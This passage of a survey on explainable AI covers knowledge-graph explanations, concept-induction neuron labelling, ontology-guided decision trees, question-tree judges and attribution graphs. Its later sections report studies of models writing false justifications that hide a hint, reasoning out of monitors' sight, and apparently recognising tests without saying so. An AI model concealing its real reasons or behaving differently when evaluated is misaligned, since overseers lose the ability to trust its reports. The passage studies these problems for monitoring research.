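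*KG4RecEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader test with ten recommenders and four datasets, but changed the graph before training. For book recommendations from Amazon data, eight of the ten did better when the graph was replaced with a record of which users had chosen which books. Some models did need the graph. On film data, the same replacement lowered KGRec's score from 0.672 to 0.533. Because these models learned without the original graph, the results show whether a recommender needs the graph, but not whether a model trained with it uses it.

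Neither experiment checks an individual explanation. *Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024) proposes tests that do, such as adding an irrelevant path to see whether the method gives it a low weight, and training the model several times to see whether the same paths rank highest. Paths that the model generates itself also need checking, because they can contain links that don't exist in the graph. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (2023) measured how often this happened and found that it was more common in longer paths.

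### Paths for a laboratory

Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026), in *Hakken*, describe a system that predicts undiscovered relationships in biomedicine. Its predictor combines a graph of about 7 million triples with sentences from research papers. For each prediction, a separate program lists paths between the two items, usually two to four links long in the laboratory study. To test each path's influence, the program estimates how high the prediction would score with only that path in the graph, and how far the score would fall without it.

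This is better than choosing a path because it looks plausible. But the program makes both estimates with a surrogate model, so they are reliable only to the extent that the surrogate matches the real predictor. The paths also can't show what the sentences from papers contributed to the prediction.

Biologists, who could see the paths, chose three predictions to test in the laboratory. The tests confirmed two of them, leading to the discoveries that the gene TP53 affects the activity of another gene, BAMBI, and that the enzyme RAF1 affects the activity of the gene TNF. However, the experiments tested the predicted relationships, not the intermediate steps in the paths, so they don't confirm the explanations. Lonardi and colleagues point out more generally that explaining a model's score doesn't reveal causes in the real world.

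### What is missing or wrong in the graph

An explanation built from a graph can only use what the graph contains. Kelpie found that models trained on YAGO3-10 predicted where people were born from the football teams they played for. For example, the model placed Gabriel Gómez's birth in Panama City because he played for Tauro, a Panamanian club. Adding the same kind of fact to other people changed their predicted birthplaces too, so the explanation was faithful. The graph has few personal details and a great deal about football, which made a weak clue the best one available. (Gaps that follow social lines raise further problems of bias.)

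The real reason for a prediction may also be missing from the graph. To explain why a model predicted that Moe Howard acted in a certain film, Kelpie listed four of his other films. Howard was one of the Three Stooges, and the model had learned that the same actors kept appearing together. But the graph doesn't include the group, so only a reader who already knows about it would understand why those films matter.

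A correct prediction can also look wrong because the relationship is missing from the graph. Besold and colleagues point out that their tests count a predicted relationship as an error if no later paper reports it, though scientists may not have discovered it yet.

False facts are harder to notice. Raman and colleagues found wrong relations in the original graphs they used, and some of their deliberate corruptions accidentally fixed these errors. Suppose the bank's graph lists Ana as a member of the textile workers' union because a clerk confused her with someone of the same name. Kelpie could correctly identify this fact as the reason for the model's prediction of Delmar Textiles. The explanation would pass every removal test, and the bank would discover the mistake only by asking Ana or the union.

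## Can an ontology describe what a neural network has learned?

The words in an ontology can describe a neural network even if the network has never used them. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe one method, in which researchers pick a concept and train a small detector to look for it in the network's internal activity. Concept induction instead starts with one part of the network and searches an ontology for a class description that fits whatever activates that part.

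### How a neuron gets a label

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied concept induction to a network that sorts photos into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and streets. The network's last hidden layer has 64 units, or neurons, and each outputs a number for every photo. For neuron 1, the method worked like this:

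1. The researchers ran 1,370 photos through the network. The highest output of neuron 1 was 10.90.
2. Photos that produced at least 80% of this maximum (8.72) became positive examples. Photos that produced at most 20% (2.18) became negative examples, and the researchers ignored the rest.
3. Each photo came with a list of the objects in it, which the network had not seen in training. A program matched the objects' names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
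4. A search program looked for a class description that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The best candidate for neuron 1 was "crosswalk".
5. The researchers searched Google Images for "cross walk" and ran 186 of the new photos through the network. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated neuron 1, compared with 28.9% of photos found with the other neurons' labels.

In logical notation, the search in step 4 looks for a description $E$ such that the knowledge base $K$ implies $E(p)$ for every positive example $p$ but does not imply $E(n)$ for any negative example $n$. A perfect description often doesn't exist, so the program ranks candidates by coverage:

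$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{\text{positives that fit } E + \text{negatives that do not}}{\text{all examples}}$$

Every label the search proposed had a coverage above 0.96, including "crosswalk" at 0.994, but most failed the test with new photos. A label passed if at least 80% of the new photos for it activated the neuron. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated, and only 20 of the other 50 got a label that passed. One label, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of its new photos activated the neuron.

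Coverage can be high for bad labels because negative examples count as much as positive ones. Suppose five photos activate a neuron strongly and 1,000 activate it weakly. A label that fits none of the 1,005 photos would still score 0.995. And with two million classes to choose from, a search can easily find one that fits a handful of photos by chance.

### What does a confirmed label establish?

The researchers had set aside a fifth of the new photos for a statistical test. For 19 of the 20 confirmed labels, all except "building", photos that matched the label activated the neuron significantly more strongly than other photos did.

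Most of the neurons also responded to many photos that didn't match their labels:

| Label | Matching photos that activate the neuron | Other photos that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain and bushes | 87% | 25% |
| Crosswalk | 89% | 29% |
| Lid and soap dispenser | 99% | 79% |
| Central reservation (of a road) | 96% | 85% |

Even the crosswalk neuron is therefore a poor crosswalk detector. If one photo in ten showed a crosswalk, only about a quarter of the photos that activated the neuron would show one. Some of the photos without crosswalks that activated it showed other parts of roads, and several showed bushes.

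The responses were also weaker than they first appear. Dalal and colleagues report that 91% of the 47 crosswalk photos in the statistical test activated neuron 1 at 8.72 or higher. The average output for all 47 would then be at least 7.9, but they report 4.17. The percentages make sense only if they include every photo that activated the neuron, however weakly.

A different label can pass the same test. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, gave GPT-4 the lists of objects in the positive and negative photos and asked what distinguished them. For neuron 1, GPT-4 proposed "street scene". Of the photos found with that label, 92% activated the neuron, compared with 30% of other photos, about the same as for "crosswalk". The test can't show which label is right, or whether the neuron responds to something that streets and crosswalks have in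 common.

Across the whole layer, GPT-4's labels passed both tests for 25 neurons, and concept induction's labels passed both for 19. But GPT-4 used only 12 different labels for its 25 neurons, and several, such as "bathroom" and "living room", were scenes the network had been trained to recognise. Concept induction's labels were more varied and specific. The researchers also prefer concept induction because people can inspect its logical reasoning, whereas GPT-4 is a black box. This helps anyone who wants to know where a label came from, but it doesn't make the label a better description of the neuron.

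### A vocabulary of edges and textures

The Wikipedia classes name objects, so they suit the last layers of an image network, where neurons tend to respond to whole objects. Earlier layers respond more to lines, colours and textures. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) gave the search a vocabulary for these features.

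Their study follows up on a worrying finding that networks trained on farm photos could often classify a photo from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that showed little or nothing of the plant. On one set of crop and weed photos, they averaged 91% accuracy from such patches, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two classes. Unequal class sizes explain part of the effect, but the networks also seemed to have learned from the background.

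To find out what hidden neurons respond to in these patches, the researchers described each patch by 338 measurements, such as the strength of its edges or the coarseness of its texture. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made every interval a class in an ontology. A description of a neuron might be "patches whose third texture value is between 0.105 and 0.150". They searched for descriptions using 70% of the patches and tested them on the remaining 30%. A description passed if the neuron responded more strongly to patches that fit it than to other patches, and the difference was statistically significant and at least medium in size.

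The study covered five datasets, four network designs and three depths within each network. It paired neurons with families of measurements, making 105,000 pairs. The search produced a testable description for 48,013 pairs, and 13,164 of those descriptions passed a significance test, which is 27.4% of the tested pairs and 12.5% of all pairs. Chance alone would produce only about 2,400 significant results, so it is not a plausible explanation for this many.

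The average pass rate fell with depth, from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in deeper layers and 12.0% in the deepest. Part of this drop comes from the choice of tests. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which measurements to try at each depth, and the two most successful families (edges and a type of texture filter) were tried only in the middle layers. But the rate also fell within families tested at every depth, from 55.2% to 46.6% to 33.6% for one set of texture measurements. The most likely explanation is that deep neurons combine edges and textures into patterns that this vocabulary can't easily express.

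A pass rate therefore depends on how well the vocabulary suits a layer, and it doesn't show how much a network relies on the background. The networks for cassava leaves depended heavily on background patches but had the lowest pass rate of the five datasets (19.2%), while those for sugarcane had the highest (40.5%) and depended on background patches only moderately. Dalal and colleagues also point out that their results don't establish which features influence a network's decisions.

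### Erasing a concept from the picture

One way to find out whether something in a photo influences the output is to remove it. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automate this for image classifiers. A multimodal language model lists the things it finds in a photo, a second program outlines each of them, and a third erases one at a time and fills the gap with plausible background. The classifier then runs on the edited photo. The influence of a concept $k$ is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

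$$s_{x,k} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_k)$$

Here $x$ is the original photo and $\tilde{x}_k$ is the photo without $k$. The method needs no access to the network's neurons, so it would work on a classifier whose owner keeps its internals secret.

For one standard network, erasing the most influential item in each photo reduced confidence by 94% on average. Erasing the items chosen by CE-FAM, an earlier method that does look inside the network, reduced it by 84%. A drop in confidence is much better evidence of influence than a matching label, but its size partly depends on how much of the picture is erased. In photos of macaws, erasing "parrot" caused one of the largest drops, as expected, because it removes the whole bird. The finding that erasing the beak or the eye had little effect is more informative.

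The names can also be more specific than what the model relies on. "Youth" was one of the influential concepts for a model called SigLIP on photos of volleyball. But a program has to erase a young person to erase youth from a photo, and the model may have needed a person of any age. Replacing the young players with older ones would better test whether youth matters.

Russo and colleagues store the results as a knowledge graph that links each photo to its predicted class, its concepts and the measured effects. They call the graph an ontology because it has formally defined classes and a reasoner can check it for consistency. A reasoner can detect that someone has entered a photo as a concept, but not that the label "youth" is misleading. A user can query the graph, for example for the average effect of a concept across all photos of macaws, and a language model turns the answers into a report.

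The researchers also tested whether the graph improves the reports. Thirty people gave reports written from the graph an average rating of 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for reports written from a plain text summary of the same evidence. The reports covered only five classes. The raters judged them against a set of images, so a report could earn a high rating for matching the images even if it described the classifier badly.

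### A tree that prefers general concepts

An ontology can also influence which tests appear in a surrogate tree. Trepan, the algorithm that copies a network by having it classify generated cases, normally chooses tests by information gain. Trepan Reloaded, a version by Confalonieri and colleagues, favours features that correspond to general concepts, on the theory that people understand these more easily.

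It first calculates how specific each feature $X$ is, a quantity called its information content:

$$IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log |\text{subConcepts}(X)|}{\log |\text{sub}(T)|}$$

The top of the fraction counts the concepts at or below $X$ in the ontology, and the bottom counts all the concepts that appear in the ontology $T$. The algorithm then reduces the information gain of specific features:

$$IG'(X, S) = (1 - IC(X)) \times IG(X, S)$$

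Here $S$ is the set of cases that the test would divide. If a feature isn't in the ontology, its adjusted gain is zero.

The worked example in the paper uses a small loan ontology with 13 concepts by the researchers' count. Twelve of them are at or below Entity, the most general named class. Only two are at or below LoanApplicant: the class itself and the empty class, which logic places below every other. The same formula can be applied to Gender, which has four (itself, Male, Female and the empty class):

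| Concept | Concepts at or below it | Information content | Share of gain it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 12 | 1 − log 12 / log 13 = 0.03 | 97% |
| Gender | 4 | 1 − log 4 / log 13 = 0.46 | 54% |
| LoanApplicant | 2 | 1 − log 2 / log 13 = 0.73 | 27% |

(The paper gives 0.04 for Entity, which is a small error.) A feature as specific as LoanApplicant would need about 3.6 times the information gain of one as general as Entity to be chosen over it.

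### Did people understand the trees better?

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the method on two small networks, one for loans and one for heart disease. From each network they extracted three trees with the original Trepan and three with Trepan Reloaded, in small, medium and large sizes. Their 63 volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances. Twenty-eight had a PhD, and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. Each person worked on either loans or heart disease, without being told which trees came from which method.

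People did four tasks. In the classification task, they used a tree to decide a case, such as whether the bank would grant a loan to a man with two children and an income over €50,000. In the inspection task, they judged statements about which features could affect a result. In the "empowerment" task, they identified what someone could do to change an unfavourable result. In the comparison task, they saw two trees side by side and rated which was easier to understand.

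| Task | Correct, original Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Average time, original | Average time, Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

People were also more confident with the ontology-guided trees and rated them easier to understand. In the side-by-side comparison, they preferred the ontology-guided trees at small and medium sizes, but among large trees the preference was clear only for loans. The improvement in empowerment answers was also statistically clear only for loans.

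Fidelity fell only slightly, by a tenth of a percentage point for loans and about one point for heart disease (from 89.23% to 88.17%). *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the study, argues that such a loss is "well worth it". It points out that anyone who refused to give up any fidelity would have to keep the original network and give up on understanding it.

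The results are encouraging, but they come from only six pairs of trees. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between people and for the trees' size and shape, so the slightly simpler structure of the ontology-guided trees probably doesn't explain the improvement. It didn't account for the possibility that these particular trees happened to be easier for other reasons. It is harder to tell whether general concepts helped, because the two methods also chose from different sets of features. Comparing the methods using only the features in the ontology would separate the effect of general concepts from the effect of the different feature sets.

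### Gender first, credit history never

The formulas explain why the small loan tree from Trepan Reloaded tests gender first and leaves out credit history and education, which the original Trepan's tree uses. Confalonieri and colleagues point out that gender is a more abstract concept in their ontology than being married or self-employed, so the algorithm favours it. Credit history and education don't appear because their adjusted gain is always zero.

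The preference for gender can be strong. In the published part of the ontology, Gender keeps twice as large a share of its gain as a class whose only subclass is the empty class. If "married" were such a class, a gender test with a gain of 0.06 would rank above a marriage test with a gain of 0.10. This advantage comes from Gender's two subclasses, Male and Female. If the ontology's author had left them out, Gender would have no advantage, even though the network would be the same.

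So gender's place at the root of the tree is poor evidence that the network relies mainly on gender. Ana might look at the tree and conclude that the bank refused her because she is a woman. She could be right, but she can't tell from the tree. The bank could find out more by changing only the gender on her application and running the network again.

The missing credit history may be worse, because a reader couldn't tell from the tree that it's missing. If the network refused Ana mainly because of a missed payment three years ago, no tree built with this method could include that reason, however large. As with the postcode in the earlier example, high fidelity wouldn't reveal the gap.

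This also affects how to interpret the user study, which counted answers as correct if they agreed with the tree, not the network. One inspection question asked whether a woman's level of education could affect the outcome. If education affects the network's decision but the tree never tests it, the "correct" answer is no, and a participant who understood the tree perfectly would be wrong about how the bank decides.

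The 2019 paper suggests that the method could help to find bias in a model. The method would currently be unreliable for this, because it can wrongly flag a feature that it favours and can't show a feature that isn't listed.

A tree that people understand better is still useful, since they may learn no more from a more faithful tree that they misread. But it is of little use if it omits the feature that decided the case. The bank could avoid this omission by adding credit history to its ontology, or by changing the algorithm so that unlisted features keep some of their information gain. At the very least, it could list the features that the tree could not use.

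### Distinctions without a word

A bank knows that credit history exists, so it can notice that the term is missing from its ontology. *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining* (Gronewald, Emrich and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes a procedure for handling such gaps and illustrates it with a pre-demolition building inspection. A program classifies a door as a fire door, partly because of its seal. The inspector finds that the seal stops only smoke, so the door is a smoke-control door, a type that the ontology doesn't fully define. The system records the correction, and such corrections can lead to a revision of the ontology. The proposal leaves open who should have the authority to approve revisions. At the bank, it could be the people who would have to defend the refusals.

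A network may also use distinctions that nobody has noticed, which is a harder problem. In the agricultural study, the researchers tried to describe neurons using a family of 72 shape measurements. All 7,759 runs that returned an answer gave "Thing", the class that contains everything. The neurons responded strongly to some patches and weakly to others, but the search found no better description of the difference using those measurements.

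The relevant pattern may also be spread over many neurons. No photo of paper towels and jars activated the neuron with that label. But when Dalal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of all 64 neurons in the layer, it recognised photos of paper towels with 92% accuracy, so the layer did carry the information. Searching every group of neurons for such patterns is impossible, because 64 neurons form about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ groups.

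A larger vocabulary would help with some of these cases, but it would also give the search more chances to find an accidental match. Researchers could even add a new class for whatever activates a particular neuron, but the class would explain nothing about the neuron if people couldn't tell what its members have in common.

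## Do trees and graphs show how a language model reasons?

Suppose the bank gives Ana's application to a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model replies that the bank should refuse her because her employer's parent company is insolvent. Anyone can read that reason, but the model produced it by the same kind of unreadable arithmetic as any other neural network, on a far larger scale. A tree or graph can store the facts the model looks up, rearrange the reasoning it writes, fix the questions it has to answer, or map the activity inside it.

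### Looking up facts in a knowledge graph

Language models learn many facts in training, but they get some wrong and invent others, so engineers sometimes let a model search a knowledge graph and answer from the triples it finds. The path it followed through the graph can then serve as an explanation.

*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm that places screws into angled holes. A separate model predicts whether each placement will succeed. The graph records the robot's tasks, the models that handle them, those models' training data, and explanations of their predictions.

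One test question asked which tasks a dataset from September 2024 influences. The language model, a version of GPT-4o, found the answer like this:

1. The program gave the model a list of the graph's classes, and the model picked "Dataset".
2. The model picked the dataset with the matching name as its starting point.
3. The program retrieved the facts around that point. The model could then ask for more or reply that it had enough. (The search also stops when a request brings back nothing new.)
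4. The model wrote its answer, which was that the only task linked to this dataset is screw placement.

The log of this search accurately records what the program retrieved, and a user can check every triple. It doesn't show why the model chose "Dataset" or why it stopped when it did, which matters for the word "only". A path can prove that the dataset is linked to screw placement, but to justify "only", the model must also have looked everywhere relevant and the graph must have no gaps (a closed-world assumption).

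The log also doesn't show that the retrieved facts determined the answer. In this example they almost certainly did, because GPT-4o is very unlikely to have learned in training what one robotics dataset was for. But if a model retrieves a well-known fact from the graph, such as that Santiago is the capital of Chile, it might have given the same answer without it.

One way to test whether a model relies on the path it cites is to change the graph. If someone replaces Santiago with Valparaíso and the model still answers "Santiago", the cited path did not determine the answer. This takes much less work than the removal tests for link predictors, because the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't need retraining. The bank could delete Delmar Group's insolvency from the graph and submit Ana's application again. It would have to run each version several times, since a language model's answers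 can vary. It would also have to try deleting facts together, because either of two facts may be enough for a refusal on its own.

Results of such tests may not carry over from one model to another. Chlenski and colleagues found that removing the same sentence from a prompt can affect two models quite differently, and Raman and colleagues got mixed results when they corrupted the graphs behind question-answering systems. So a bank that changes its language model can't assume the new one uses the graph the way the old one did.

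Bayer and colleagues asked 20 people with professional experience in AI to rate the system's answers for helpfulness, structure and length. The average ratings were middling to high. The researchers had already checked that the answers were correct, so that people would judge only the presentation. Good ratings therefore don't show that the answers depended on the path.

For some questions, the language model also explains a different model's prediction. If a worker asks why the system predicts that a placement will fail, the graph can supply stored scores for how much each feature, such as the screw's shape, contributed to the prediction, and the language model puts those scores into words. Its explanation can be no more faithful to the predictor than the scores are, and the language model can add errors when it describes them.

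### Redrawing written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. A program can divide this text into steps and draw an arrow from each step to the conclusions it supports. In Ana's case, "income is under €30,000" and "eight months in the job" might both point to "insecure income", which points to "refuse". The drawing may help a reader notice an unsupported step, but it can show only what the model wrote.

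In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to exam questions and checked how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A graph drawn from a model's written reasoning in the other cases would have no node for the hint. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

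Older experiments support the same conclusion. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) cites one study in which models gave biased answers and justified them without mentioning the source of the bias, and another in which cutting short or corrupting the written reasoning often left the answer unchanged. If removing a step doesn't change the answer, a graph with an arrow from that step to the answer is misleading.

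However, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps even when the text never mentions it. According to Exame, for at least some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore better evidence of how often models disclose a hint than of how often their reasoning is faithful. Disclosure still matters in itself for Ana. If her postcode led the model to write three sentences about "regional economic risk", she couldn't tell from them that her postcode was the reason for the refusal, even if they were part of how the model reached it.

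Plausible reasoning may also mislead whoever checks it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. Exame reports that the checking model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI, which makes both models, hasn't published the number of cases or explained the difference, so there is reason to be cautious about this result. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

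Models are also becoming less dependent on written steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the institute's tests, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed only six-minute problems. In the institute's report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

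In research at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their design. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. A model that can solve a problem without written steps can still write a chain of thought, but it may not have used that text to reach its answer.

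This trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. Afterwards, the reasoning predicted unsafe responses better and had more influence on the final answer. The second result is more relevant to a graph that claims to show the model's reasons, because a text can help to predict an answer without having caused it.

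### Making the model follow a tree

A program can also divide a decision into questions and use a model only to answer them. *SemTree* describes decision trees whose tests are plain-language questions, each with written criteria for answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". A model called the judge answers each question on the path taken through the tree.

Experts or a language model can write the questions. The algorithm then orders them by information gain, as it did for the bank's tree. Here, though, its table of past cases contains the judge's answers instead of recorded facts such as income, so the tree is fitted to how one particular judge answers.

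Gao and colleagues tested the method on ShARC, a collection of cases in which someone asks whether a written rule applies to them. There are four possible decisions: "yes", "no", "irrelevant" and "more information needed". They used the same judge, a commercial model called JEV, for all 8,276 test cases:

| How JEV decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly, in one step | 68.23% |
| With a tree built for a different judge | 47.87% |
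| With a tree built on its own answers to 12 questions | 64.39% |
| With a tree built after adding 8 questions aimed at earlier errors | 67.70% |

The best tree was only about half a percentage point, or 44 cases, less accurate than asking JEV directly, and it used an average of 2.99 questions per case. Neither approach is very accurate, so about a third of the paths accurately show how a wrong decision was reached.

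The tree built for another judge did badly because the two models answer the same questions differently. On one question, asked about the same 5,243 cases, the original judge answered "yes" 199 times, "no" 5,044 times and "unknown" never. JEV answered "yes" 2,156 times, "no" 1,843 times and "unknown" 1,244 times. Thousands of cases would therefore go down different branches. The two trees came from different sets of questions, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap between 47.87% and 64.39%. Still, a bank that replaced its judge without rebuilding the tree could get much worse decisions, even though the questions would be just as readable.

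One of the test cases involved the rule that people who are new to tax credits need to order a claim form. The user asked whether she needed to order one, but had said only where she lived. Her path was:

1. Does her situation confirm a required condition? Unknown (probability 0.94).
2. Is her question about the subject of the rule? Yes (0.90).
3. Does her situation show that the condition is not met? Unknown (0.79).
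4. Decision: more information needed.

Unlike a chain of thought, this is the procedure that produced the decision, and it looks like sensible reasoning. But the third question made no difference, because all three answers lead to "more information needed" at that point in the tree. Another question in the tree also has no effect, and together the two came up in 1,786 test cases, more than a fifth of the total. As with the redundant paths that Izza and colleagues found, the record is true but contains tests that the result didn't need. Someone who notices this can remove both questions without changing any decision.

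The tree also uses answers in ways few people would expect. A person would probably ask first whether the rule is relevant, but in the tree that question comes up only if the judge can't tell whether a required condition has been met. This works fairly well, because all 502 cases with the correct answer "irrelevant" went down that branch, and the tree identified 450 of them. But the tree is using the judge's uncertainty as a statistical clue, and a reader can't see that from a path that begins with "unknown".

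### What the judge does not explain

The tree shows how the program combined the judge's answers, but not how the judge reached any of them. Gao and colleagues give an example from Chinese shopping listings. The policy forbids claims that a product makes people taller, except for claims about children's development. A listing for a seaweed calcium product broke this rule, but the program missed it. The path shows that the judge correctly identified the claim about height, then answered "yes" to whether it concerned children, with a probability of 0.51. The listing didn't mention a child, a teenager or any age. A reviewer can use the path to find the wrong answer, but not to learn why the judge gave it.

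A bank could hide almost all the reasoning behind a decision in one such answer. Suppose its tree contains the question "Does the applicant have insecure income?", the judge answers "yes", and the path ends in REFUSE. Ana would know which question decided her case, but not whether the answer was based on her eight months at Delmar, the company's finances or her postcode. Splitting the question into narrower ones would help, but the tree still wouldn't show how the judge answered each one.

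Splitting a question into parts can also change the decisions. When JEV judged 65 listings against the whole clause at once, it flagged 42, 24 of them wrongly, and missed no violations. When it answered separate questions about the claim and the exemption, it wrongly flagged only 5 but missed 3 violations.

For the same reason, the tree doesn't explain what JEV does when someone asks it directly, even though the two approaches are almost equally accurate on ShARC. A path through the tree explains a decision only if the program made that decision by running the tree.

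When a tree makes the decisions, people can correct the procedure. Gao and colleagues also built a tree that sorts bank customers' queries into 77 types. It got 553 test queries wrong, and in 542 of them at least one answer on the path was wrong. After they adjusted the threshold for accepting an answer, reworded 14 questions and trained the judge on 83 corrected answers, accuracy rose from 82.04% to 86.16%. Correcting a surrogate tree or a redrawn chain of thought would not change how the original model decides.

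### A graph of the activity inside the model

An attribution graph is an attempt to show the computation behind the judge's answer, which the answer itself doesn't reveal. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are patterns of activity inside the model, called features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to other features and to the model's next word.

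*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might just have learned that Dallas and Austin often occur together. The graph contained evidence of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model towards naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". But the graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

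The researchers then replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate step changed the answer as the graph predicted.

The method can also reveal when a model's written explanation doesn't match its computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. The graph showed one group of features estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. A graph drawn from the written explanation would have shown a procedure that the model didn't use.

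### The approximations behind the graph

The nodes in an attribution graph are features of a second network, which the researchers train to imitate parts of the language model. They do this because a single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things. Only a few of the second network's features are active at once, which makes them easier to label. This network is a kind of surrogate that copies the model's internal steps as well as its outputs, but its fidelity is limited. In a test on a smaller model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original only about half the time when it ran alone.

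The researchers add "error nodes" to make the graph match the original network on a particular prompt. These nodes make up the difference between the two networks but have no interpretation. If much of a decision passes through them, readers can see that part of the explanation is missing, but not what that part is.

The researchers also hold fixed the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word. With that pattern frozen, the contribution of one feature $s$ to another feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

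$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the second. If a Texas feature had an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it would contribute 2. But this calculation leaves out how the model came to use the word "Dallas", and for some prompts that is the most important part.

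The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the weaker nodes and group similar features by hand. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only part of the mechanism. The Dallas graph is one of the successes, and it traces how the model produced a single word after a short sentence. A refusal that followed several pages of Ana's documents would be much harder to trace.

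An arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" is only as informative as those two labels, and labels can be misleading. The "crosswalk" neuron, for example, responded to plenty of photos without crosswalks. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any text with a religious or awestruck tone, and sometimes to text with no obvious connection. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

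Cammarata questions whether a second network is necessary, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and reports that people can understand most units in models of up to trillions of parameters. The paper attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and the design of one old image network. If that is right, researchers could draw graphs from a model's own units and avoid the errors of a replacement. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and even after labelling the units, researchers would still have to trace how they produce a particular answer.

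### From complete accounts to partial ones

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its main aim, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to seek a full understanding of how neural networks work by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

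Two of the leading teams no longer treat a full map of a model's reasoning as their main goal, so it would be unwise for the bank to rely on one becoming available soon. Their decisions don't prove that a full map is impossible, and researchers can still use attribution graphs to answer narrow questions, such as whether a model used Texas as an intermediate step.

One newer approach translates a model's internal activity directly into sentences, without a graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. One turns a list of numbers representing this activity into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

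Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found signs that the model believed it was being tested when it hadn't written so. The Decoder reports in *AI safety tests have a new problem* that the descriptions indicated this belief more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it in most of them. The researchers had to confirm the findings in their case studies with other methods, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Lindsey thinks testing and improving techniques that inspect a model's activity directly is increasingly urgent, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

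## Do people understand these explanations and decide better with them?

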